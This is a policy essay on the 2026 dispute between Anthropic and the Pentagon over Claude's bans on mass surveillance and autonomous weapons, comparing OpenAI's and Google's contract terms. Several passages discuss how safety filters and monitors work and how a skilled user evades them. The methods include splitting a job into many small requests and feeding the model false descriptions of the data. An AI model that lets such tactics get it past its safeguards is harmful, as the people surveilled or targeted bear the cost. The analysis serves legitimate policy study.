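One solution is to write the exceptions in advance. Michael himself says Anthropic granted one for a defense system that uses AI to aim a laser at a swarm of drones attacking a base, and that the company was open to automation in Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield. His hardest examples may not have needed exceptions, because the prohibition was on lethal autonomous warfare and destroying an incoming missile kills nobody. Michael replied that he could not list every exception for a department of three million people, "nor can I predict the future." That is a fair objection, but it supports writing exceptions broadly, for whole categories such as missile defense. It justifies removing the prohibition only if the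 unforeseen cases are likely to include many in which AI ought to kill without human oversight.

A more basic objection is that suppliers attach conditions to many products, and nobody calls those conditions a veto. Software licenses, for example, commonly restrict copying and modification. Anthropic barred two uses of its product in its terms, but the military remained free to pursue both with another supplier's product.

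The Pentagon usually responds by comparing Claude with an aircraft. "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," Michael said he told Anthropic, adding that the military makes that decision when it buys from Boeing or Lockheed. Semafor's reporting on the January memorandum described the same view, that decisions about use belong to the military, as they do with any weapon it buys.

The comparison works well against a limit on purpose, such as the ban on mass surveillance, but less well against one based on reliability. Aircraft also come with maximum speeds and loads, and Amodei's main reason for the weapons prohibition was that Claude could not yet do the job safely. The Pentagon can still answer that the limits in an aircraft manual are warnings to the pilot, and that the air force can choose to exceed them in an emergency, whereas Anthropic's contract left that choice with Anthropic.

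Whether a supplier's conditions amount to a veto depends mostly on whether the buyer has an alternative. While Claude had no competitor on the classified systems, limiting how it could be used came close to limiting the military itself. The same conditions would have been an inconvenience if the military had been able to choose among four interchangeable models.

### Decision sovereignty and replaceable models

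Two scholars have proposed building military systems so that no supplier can acquire that much influence. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep authority over an AI-supported decision even when companies provide the models. The state would control six things:

- which model outputs may inform which actions
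- how tasks are divided among models and human reviewers
- when a model is updated, replaced or rolled back
- refusals and limits on use
- the records needed for later review
- final approval of any action

Suppliers can erode this control without meaning to. Wei and Shu describe five ways this can happen: building restrictions into a model or its terms, changing the model through updates, being able to withdraw it, leaving the user unable to see why it suppressed an answer, and gradually getting the institution used to the model's limits. They regard use restrictions as normal in commerce, but argue that in a military system that relies heavily on one model, the same restrictions can determine what the state can do in practice.

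They propose putting the supplier's model inside software that the state owns. Suppose an intelligence officer asks for an analysis of ship movements near a port. The system first labels the data with its source and reliability. One or more commercial models then produce an analysis, which the state's software converts into a common format. If one model refuses or goes offline, the software sends the task to another. A separate layer applies the government's own rules and calls in human reviewers, and an authorized official decides whether to act. The system logs each step, including the version of the model, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

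Wei and Shu also propose that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon would have failed this test for much of its classified work in early 2026, and was close to passing it by September. Michael's reason for wanting several models went beyond the dispute. He told Vincent and other reporters that any single model might fall behind its competitors.

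The proposal is an outline, and nobody has shown that it works. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and withhold the inner workings of their design, the "Energetic Paradigm," as a trade secret. Shu's listed affiliation is an institute of the same name. Still, the central idea is ordinary engineering, and Hegseth had already ordered something like it. In the memorandum that required "any lawful use" terms, he also told program managers to build AI systems from parts they could replace "at commercial velocity."

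If the Pentagon achieved that, it would lose most of its practical reasons for demanding the clause from every supplier. Software could automatically send a task that Anthropic forbids to a company that allows it. A supplier's list of forbidden uses would then limit little beyond that supplier's own product, which would also considerably weaken the accountability argument.

Three difficulties would remain. Someone would still have to recognize which tasks fall under which supplier's terms. The alternative model may be worse at the task. Being able to switch models doesn't help if every capable supplier forbids the same use, so the Pentagon would need at least one supplier without the restriction, or a model of its own.

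Grogan (2026) recommends the second course in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. A government can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are publicly available, and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it. Grogan observes that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions, which is awkward for the Pentagon. The best open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones by some months.

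Wei and Shu's design also requires an authorized person or institution to approve an attack, so a model's output can never trigger one directly. The Pentagon might not welcome this rule. It is close to Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare, except that the state would set the rule and could change it. Michael wants more flexibility, and has said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, SecurityWeek reported.

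### Refusing to buy and penalizing the seller

All four arguments support the Pentagon's right to turn down a product whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic accepts that right. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Thayer, in turn, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

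Declaring the company a danger to national security needs a further argument, which the America First Policy Institute offered in April. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says a company that sells into the defense system cannot then claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology. The institute argues that once the company's product is part of military operations, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

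The strongest practical argument for this view is that if the Pentagon had only refused to buy Claude directly, prime contractors could still have built it into their products, leaving the Pentagon dependent on terms it had rejected. Barring Claude from subcontracts prevents this. But the Pentagon could also have told contractors which models it would accept, without calling Anthropic a risk to the nation. The Pentagon had also used Claude under the two prohibitions from the start, so Anthropic did not impose them after the Pentagon had come to rely on it.

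The penalty had little outside support. The appeals court's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and one for the government, from Thayer. The government still won, two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

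Democratic Senator Ed Markey had objected while the designation was still a threat. In a February 27 letter to Hegseth, he called threatening to punish a company for keeping basic safeguards "a chilling abuse of government power" (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

None of the four arguments can justify Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. If a company that makes boots for the army uses Claude to answer customers' emails, no commander depends on the result, and Anthropic gains no say over any military operation.

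## The supplier's case for keeping limits of its own

Anthropic defends its two prohibitions as exceptions to a policy of helping the military. The day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. A month earlier, he had given the rule behind the exceptions in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that democracies should use AI to defend themselves in any way that does not make them more like the autocracies they are defending against.

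Amodei has argued for the exceptions on three grounds: that Anthropic knows better than its customers how Claude fails, that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it thinks wrong. He tends to offer these arguments together, but they justify different limits, and some would expire long before others.

### What Anthropic allowed

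The prohibitions still allowed many military uses, and the one on surveillance protected only Americans. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's partners already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei wrote in his statement that the military was also using Claude for operational planning, modeling and simulation. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

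Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the Pentagon wanted to do (CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The figure is a loose one, since he also said he did not know the Pentagon's plans. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the military had run into either prohibition. This suggests the limits had hindered the Pentagon little, though Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and so was poorly placed to know.

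The limits were also narrower than Amodei's own worries. In the January essay, he described both domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as a "bright red line" and entirely illegitimate, but a ban on propaganda was not one of the two terms Anthropic refused to give up.

The Pentagon told CBS it had agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's draft wording only appeared to accept them, because it included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate." A limit that the buyer can set aside at will barely restricts the buyer, so the two sides still disagreed substantially even if the Pentagon had no plans for either use.

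### Knowing how the model fails

A developer trains and tests a model, and sees it fail in ways that a customer may not discover until much later. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic was "a good judge of what our models can do reliably." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy describes the uses it forbids as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready."

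If Claude selected and attacked targets by itself, it would sometimes choose the wrong ones. Amodei's examples were shooting a civilian and firing on friendly troops. He doubted that today's models would show the judgment of a human soldier.

The argument from reliability should lapse as models improve. Amodei said that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons and that the country might need them if its adversaries built them. If a later version of Claude made fewer targeting mistakes than trained soldiers, reliability would no longer be a reason to forbid the use. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon build prototypes in a controlled setting, but by Amodei's account, the Pentagon wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. His statement included no test or error rate that would end the prohibition, however, and a buyer could reasonably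 ask for one before accepting a limit meant to be temporary.

A supplier that knows how its product fails has a better reason to warn the customer than to forbid the use. When a CBS interviewer raised the comparison with Boeing, Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft fairly well, while AI is new and changing very fast. The interviewer objected that the government would never catch up. Amodei replied that it only had to catch up once, because the issues were few. That could be true of surveillance, which Congress might settle with one law, but it is less convincing about reliability, because each new model can fail in new ways.

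Amodei has another objection to autonomous weapons, which he called his main fear in the essay. He worried that there would be too few "fingers on the button," so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Autocrats today need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some will refuse certain orders. More accurate drones would remove that obstacle more completely. A limit based on this fear should therefore stay in place, however accurate drones become, until somebody outside the chain of command can stop them. Amodei suggested including branches of government other than the executive in that oversight.

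In the emails quoted in court, he argued against autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. He may have been tactful, since it is easier to tell a customer that your software isn't ready than that the customer's own leaders might use an army against the public.

### Surveillance that the law did not anticipate

Amodei writes in his essay that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe them, connect them and work out the political loyalties of much of the population. In his statement, he makes the same argument about the records of people's movements and web browsing that the government can already buy without a warrant.

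In both cases, the work required once protected people even where the law did not. AI removes that protection without a vote in Congress. An all-lawful-uses clause would permit something lawmakers never considered, so the fact that a use is legal doesn't show that the public has agreed to it.

This problem gets worse as models improve, because a model that stops confusing people with similar names becomes much better at tracking dissidents. The case for this limit should therefore get stronger as the argument that autonomous weapons are too unreliable gets weaker.

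Legislation would end the need for the limit. Amodei wrote that he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and he told CBS that a private company arguing with the Pentagon was not the right long-term solution. He defended Anthropic's limit as a stopgap, arguing that Congress moves slowly and developers see the technology first.

That is a reasonable defense of a temporary limit, but it relies on authority that engineers don't have. Although they can explain what Claude is able to find out about a person, they have no special knowledge of what a government should be allowed to find out. Amodei also went further than the argument supports when he told CBS that domestic mass surveillance is an abuse of authority "even where it's technically legal." If Congress debated and approved the practice, nobody could say the law had failed to keep up, but Amodei would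 presumably still object.

### The freedom not to sell

To answer that objection, the supplier needs its remaining argument, which is about conscience. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," Amodei told CBS, adding that the government could use another contractor. In a sworn declaration quoted by the California court, Anthropic said that giving up limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values."

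This argument does not depend on reliability, so Anthropic could decline to help with surveillance even if Claude would carry it out perfectly and Congress had expressly approved it. The company has turned down other business on similar grounds. In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a transcript of an interview program, Amodei said that Anthropic does not work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement or Customs and Border Protection, whether through Palantir or anyone else.

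A company that objects to missiles can choose not to make them, but Anthropic can't leave out the abilities it worries about, because those that let Claude analyze a foreign spy network would also let it analyze an American protest movement. A supplier that wants to sell a general-purpose model but rule out some uses has to rely largely on contract terms. This is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic was trying to govern the military when it should have been selling software.

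However, a supplier is free to refuse a sale over foolish limits as well as wise ones, and that freedom gives the Pentagon no reason to accept any of them. It means only that Anthropic was entitled to keep its limits and lose the business.

The differences between these arguments would show if circumstances changed. Suppose that by 2030 Claude selects targets more accurately than any soldier, a judge can halt any autonomous fleet, and Congress has expressly allowed the government to analyze Americans' location data in bulk. Anthropic could no longer argue that the technology isn't ready for autonomous weapons, that too few people would control them, or that lawmakers had overlooked the surveillance. It could still refuse to sell for either purpose, but it would have to say that it thought the uses were wrong, rather than that it was waiting for the technology or the law.

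### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Emily Chang asked Amodei about the strike on her Bloomberg program *The Circuit*. The interview was recorded on April 30, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, and appeared on June 10.

Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, reported that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that any use of Claude there would have been within Anthropic's limits. In the transcript, he says Chang was describing "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines." He said a human had made the final decision and that the strike illustrated why this principle mattered.

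Nobody has publicly established that Claude had any part in the strike. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude inside Maven to help generate "points of interest." Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* relayed a *New York Times* report that preliminary Pentagon investigations found that the United States was at fault and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Science Friday relayed another *Times* report, in which American officials said AI was probably not to blame.

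Amodei read his own prohibition correctly. It covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and it leaves the military free to use Claude to suggest targets that a person then approves. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) pointed out that if he didn't know how the military had used Claude, he couldn't know that it had obeyed the prohibition. He may have been assuming that the military followed its usual practice in this strike.

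Human approval can also become a formality. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that faster targeting could reduce the human decision to a "rubber stamp." Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared that work, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Amodei describes the limit as requiring a human decision, but he does not say how careful that decision has to be.

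This complicates the argument from reliability. If Claude makes mistakes that a tired officer won't catch, its developer has a reason to restrict target suggestions as well as automatic attacks. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once directed Project Maven, the Pentagon effort behind the system, warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgment. Amodei replied to Chang that suppliers have to leave military policy to military decision-makers. That is close to the Pentagon's position, so Anthropic has to explain why the two prohibitions are different.

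### Critics who want stricter limits

The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why, after Anthropic's seemingly principled stand, the military used Claude to attack Iran with "lethal autonomous weapons." By Amodei's definition, the weapons weren't autonomous as long as people chose the targets. But a reader who had heard only that Anthropic opposed killer robots could easily have missed that the company was willing to help with nearly everything before the order to fire.

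A case against any military sales follows from Anthropic's own account. The company says it cannot see what the military does with Claude or technically enforce its limits, and that it won't object to particular operations. If an operation goes wrong, the supplier may never learn whether its product contributed. A supplier that sells Claude to the military therefore has no dependable way to avoid contributing to a strike like the one on Minab, and refusing to sell to the military is the only limit it can fully enforce.

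Amodei replies that staying out of defense work also harms people. He told Chang that he worried about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and that democracies could not defend themselves if only their enemies had AI. He thought AI was more likely to prevent a world war than to cause one, partly because a country that expects others to detect its preparations may hesitate to invade.

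This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the American military will mostly use its added strength for defense. A supplier with no say over operations has to trust that it will. A simpler reply is that other companies would sell to the Pentagon anyway, as they did once it excluded Anthropic. Anthropic can't rely on that reply much, because the same reasoning would justify selling Claude for mass surveillance.

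On February 27, Fortune (2026) reported that a growing number of workers at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting the stand taken by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by getting Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. In March, according to Fortune (2026), employees of both companies also signed a court brief backing Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity. Google workers had also protested against Pentagon work in 2018.

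Neither document commits Google or OpenAI to anything. But the signatories had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor, and some support from people who build similar models makes Anthropic's limits look less like one executive's unusual opinion.

Abiri (2026), a law professor, raises a different problem in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, which examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic released in January to describe the values it wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But the document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told *TIME* that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." Abiri concludes that the right to refuse is missing where it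 would matter most.

Abiri may overstate the gap, since Anthropic's wording leaves open how much of the constitution carries over. Claude Gov's looser training is also meant to let it do intelligence work. Still, outsiders can't tell from either point what values the military version has. A supplier that defends its limits by citing its knowledge of its own models could publish more about the one the military uses.

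The Pentagon's complaint about the same document was nearly the opposite. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael calling the constitution an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws." He and Abiri both object to a company writing such important rules, but they differ greatly on who should write them. Abiri wants the public to take part, and cites a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an AI model. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. Amodei also says that elected lawmakers should settle the two military questions, so he and Abiri disagree less about who should decide than about how useful a company's limits are until then.

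### Whether the limits are good marketing

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Some say the company frightens people to hold back its competitors, while others cite its Pentagon contract as evidence that its caution is for show, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

Sacks's charge that Anthropic stokes fear to get favorable regulation applies better to the company's wider support for new AI laws than to the two prohibitions. A law against mass surveillance would restrict the government without making it harder to start a rival AI company. It would still help Anthropic, which would no longer be at a disadvantage for being the only supplier to refuse the work.

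The suspicion that caution helps Anthropic sell its products is harder to dismiss, because its leaders say something similar. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, expects customers to reward safety, according to the title of WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Dario Amodei, its CEO, says in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that he chose to sell mainly to businesses partly because they care about trust, and that this "largely aligns with our values." Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter in which the Pentagon excluded it, so the company could afford the loss. But the growth had other causes, especially demand for its coding tools, so it doesn't show that the dispute was good for business.

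Amodei answers by pointing to what the company has given up. He says it lost several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he told Chang that Anthropic had risked its future to limit how the military used its models. But on the night of the break, he had told CBS that the designation's effect would be "fairly small." He was describing what the law allowed, and Hegseth's wider ban threatened far more, but the two remarks still give very different impressions of how much Anthropic thought it was risking.

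The private emails are better evidence of Amodei's motives than either remark. The reasons he gave the public in February were the same ones he had given Michael in January, when a company interested only in publicity could have quietly traded the limits away. The emails don't rule out a commercial motive, since he could have believed in the limits and also expected customers to like them.

The supplier's motive matters to how long its limits will last, though it has no bearing on whether Claude can tell a soldier from a civilian. Abiri notes that companies tend to keep voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient, and gives the example of OpenAI, which announced personalized advertising in ChatGPT after its chief executive had called ads a last resort. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions when it lost the Pentagon's business over them, but at the time its other business was growing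 faster than it had planned for.

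## The compromise of accepting all lawful uses with technical safeguards

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon even though it says it has the same two limits as Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. The next day it published extracts from the contract and a defense of the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

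OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It accepted the clause the Pentagon wanted, which allows all lawful uses, and tried to protect these limits mainly by keeping control of the product.

### What OpenAI kept under its control

The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices," which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" around the model that includes classifiers, which are programs that separate acceptable requests or answers from forbidden ones. The company says it has full discretion over this stack and can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

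OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified AI agreement, including Anthropic's. It said other labs had weakened their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mostly on usage policies. The California court's findings suggest that this accurately described Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries, but the court's findings contradict both points.

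### The February contract, phrase by phrase

The published extracts begin by allowing "all lawful purposes," provided that each use is consistent with the law, the military's operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. These conditions add no definite prohibition, because the first excludes only what was already illegal, the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the extracts do not identify the protocols.

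OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons. Under this wording, the model may still help a person direct a weapon, for example by suggesting targets, which Anthropic also allowed. But OpenAI's ban applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." It therefore repeats requirements found in other rules, and where no other rule requires human control, it does not stop the Pentagon from letting the model direct a weapon alone.

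*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, reports no known statute specific to autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and which Hegseth can rewrite. If he changed it to let software choose targets inside a marked battle zone, and no other rule required human control there, OpenAI's sentence would no longer forbid anything in that zone, while Anthropic's prohibition would have been unaffected.

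The ban on automated decisions works the same way. The model may not take over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities." The ban therefore requires a person to approve a score that ranks citizens by loyalty only if an existing rule already does.

The contract then cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, as requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This is a useful safety rule, but it is written on the assumption that such systems will be built.

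For intelligence work, the handling of "private information" must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with a list of surveillance laws, orders and directives. The Pentagon also may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but a program with even weak constraints could fall outside that ban. A final sentence bars using the model for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police, and "other applicable law," so this limit too allows whatever the law allows.

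### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI answers that a change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today." OpenAI uses that phrase in its explanation, but it does not appear in the contract clauses the company published.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis on the website of the AI company Answer.AI, cites 150 years of Supreme Court precedent to argue that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful when someone uses the model, not when the parties signed the contract. A national security law expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* also considered OpenAI's reading highly unusual.

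OpenAI's best evidence for the freeze is the date attached to the directive. But that date appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A court might read the two together, though a company that wanted to preserve the 2023 rule on human judgment could have added a line to the contract saying so. Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that the public can't assess how the freeze works without the full agreement.

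### The surveillance amendment of March 2

Critics immediately attacked the surveillance wording, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Michael to rework it. On March 2 OpenAI published two additional sentences. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not yet signed it. Altman admitted that announcing the original deal so quickly had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

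The first new sentence provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this restriction prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

The reference to commercial data strengthened the restrictions. The February text had covered only private information, which, as Axios noted, left out location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that buying and analyzing such records is legal. This is therefore the one place where OpenAI's published terms appear to forbid something the law allows, although the Pentagon could argue otherwise based on the opening words about applicable laws.

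The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave gaps in the amendment. Agencies that collect foreign communications also pick up Americans' messages, which they call incidental collection. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), an unnamed former Pentagon official called the intent requirement "the get out of jail free card." The amendment also leaves "surveillance" undefined. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases.

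Near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data," according to the memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* relays this from *The Information*. Anthropic's phrase covered such analysis whatever its purpose, while OpenAI's amendment depends on whether someone deliberately tracked or monitored Americans. An analyst who searched purchased records for general patterns might therefore breach Anthropic's wording but not OpenAI's. That could explain why the Pentagon accepted only OpenAI's, though Amodei is the only source for the offer.

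Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Neither published sentence includes this promise. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran.

OpenAI's account of the law weakened its case. Katrina Mulligan, its national security chief, wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon said the agency's lawyers had approved the purchases. Rozenshtein suggested that the confusion arose either because OpenAI knew its red lines were fake or because it understood the contract differently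 from the Pentagon.

No later change to the surveillance terms has been made public. In September, a spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI's signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

Neither company's contract is public in full, so the comparison below covers only what the companies, the court and reporters have disclosed.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" (March 2 wording) |
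| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, whatever Pentagon policy allows | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Who judges a breach | Anthropic interprets its own policy, but depends on others to report how the military uses Claude | No judge named in the published clauses; the limits depend largely on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets; OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation |
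| Means of enforcement | Contract terms with platform partners, some trained refusals, and a monitor that cannot block anything | Cloud-only deployment, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, cleared staff, and contract terms |

Neither company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, as Rosen, in *Expert Comment*, pointed out for the University of Oxford.

### Whether filters protect better than promises

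Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that people were paying too much attention to the contract's wording and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built. Mass surveillance requires many requests, so a filter can miss some of them and still prevent it. A usage policy that nobody can monitor does little to stop a buyer who is willing to ignore it.

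The hypothetical analyst with location data from two million phones would find it harder to match those phones to names under this arrangement. A classifier might block the request, and if the analyst split the job into thousands of small requests, OpenAI might notice the pattern. If the analyst used Claude Gov, Anthropic would not see the request or the pattern.

But the analyst could remove the place names, describe the phones as foreign, and ask the model only to find groups that travel together. Amodei described this weakness in his memo. A model can't verify whether its data comes from Americans, whether it was obtained with consent, or whether a human will review the answer. He said that getting around a model's refusals was often as easy as giving it false information about the data. Overall, he estimated that such safeguards, in military use, were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater."

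Barak's own example supports part of this criticism. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might handle its audit properly without knowing why its superiors chose that person. A human auditor, he observes, goes home and reads the news, and so could learn the reason.

Amodei apparently wrote the memo within hours of the deal's announcement, before the March 2 amendment. Fortune reported that he also accused Altman of "straight up lies" and apologized after the memo leaked. OpenAI publicly answered doubts about its safeguards by saying that several layers would work together. It said it had refused to remove key protections to improve performance on national security work and would not deploy its models without them. But on March 4, Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said the safeguards' terms "are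 still being negotiated." The company had allowed three months to settle open questions, including how the technical protections would work.

Neither company has published a test that would settle the argument. Amodei's 20% was an impression, and before OpenAI had finished working out the safeguards, it said it was "confident" that mass surveillance could not happen. Filters probably protect better than a usage policy against a user who breaks the rules carelessly or needs the model to do something obviously forbidden. They protect less well against a skilled user who controls what the model is told. The written ban is stronger against a use that Pentagon lawyers have openly approved, because the buyer has to break its agreement to go ahead.

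To prevent its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping them in the cloud, since it says such weapons would need a model on the device itself. *All Lawful Use* disagrees, arguing that software in a data center could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do. Barak replies that drones are made autonomous mainly so that they keep working when an enemy jams their communications, which a cloud model can't help with. He also thinks a general-purpose model is extremely poorly suited to the job. These points make a ChatGPT-guided drone unlikely for now, but keeping models in the cloud is a weaker safeguard against using one to assign targets to many weapons while their communications still work.

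### Seeing a breach and acting on it

Because OpenAI runs the model, it has a better chance of seeing misuse than Anthropic had. How much it can see on a classified network depends on which records it keeps and which cleared employees may read them, and neither is public. The February 27 contract document that The Intercept obtained allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" and help government employees use the system. Engineers who help users are not necessarily monitoring them, and a few engineers could not watch a department with more than two million service members. The document's "System Oversight" section might explain who monitors whom, but the government redacted all of it.

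If OpenAI did detect a breach, its filters could in principle stop the work immediately. *All Lawful Use* asks whether the filters may deliberately block a lawful use that crosses one of OpenAI's red lines. If so, OpenAI's software gives it much of the veto that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic in a contract. That veto might even be stronger than a contractual one, because a filter can interrupt a task during an operation, as Michael feared would happen with Claude. If the filters may not block such uses, they enforce little more than the Pentagon's reading of the law.

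Altman's remarks to staff don't settle this. ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks* reports that he told them the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force it to override a model that refused a task. On March 3 he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," as NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reported from Bloomberg. These statements can both be true if OpenAI controls what its model will do and the Pentagon controls everything else. But any refusal that interfered with a mission would strain the arrangement. The Pentagon had already proposed contract language seeking "minimal refusal rates," which OpenAI says it rejected, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

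Termination would be a slower and riskier response. Federal contractors normally have to keep working while they dispute the government's conduct. OpenAI's deal is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible award outside the usual purchasing rules, so the company may have negotiated better exit terms, but the published extracts don't include any. OpenAI would also have to consider what happened to the last supplier that fell out with the Pentagon.

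### Google's terms

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks on April 27, allowing use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose," according to Tom's Hardware. The reported terms give Google less control than OpenAI claims to have. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, *The Information* reported, and has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," a phrase quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

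The duty to adjust filters undermines the main argument for the compromise. If the buyer can have a filter loosened, the filter constrains the buyer only until the buyer requests a change. The strength of the safeguard therefore depends largely on whether Google can refuse a particular request, which is unclear from the published wording.

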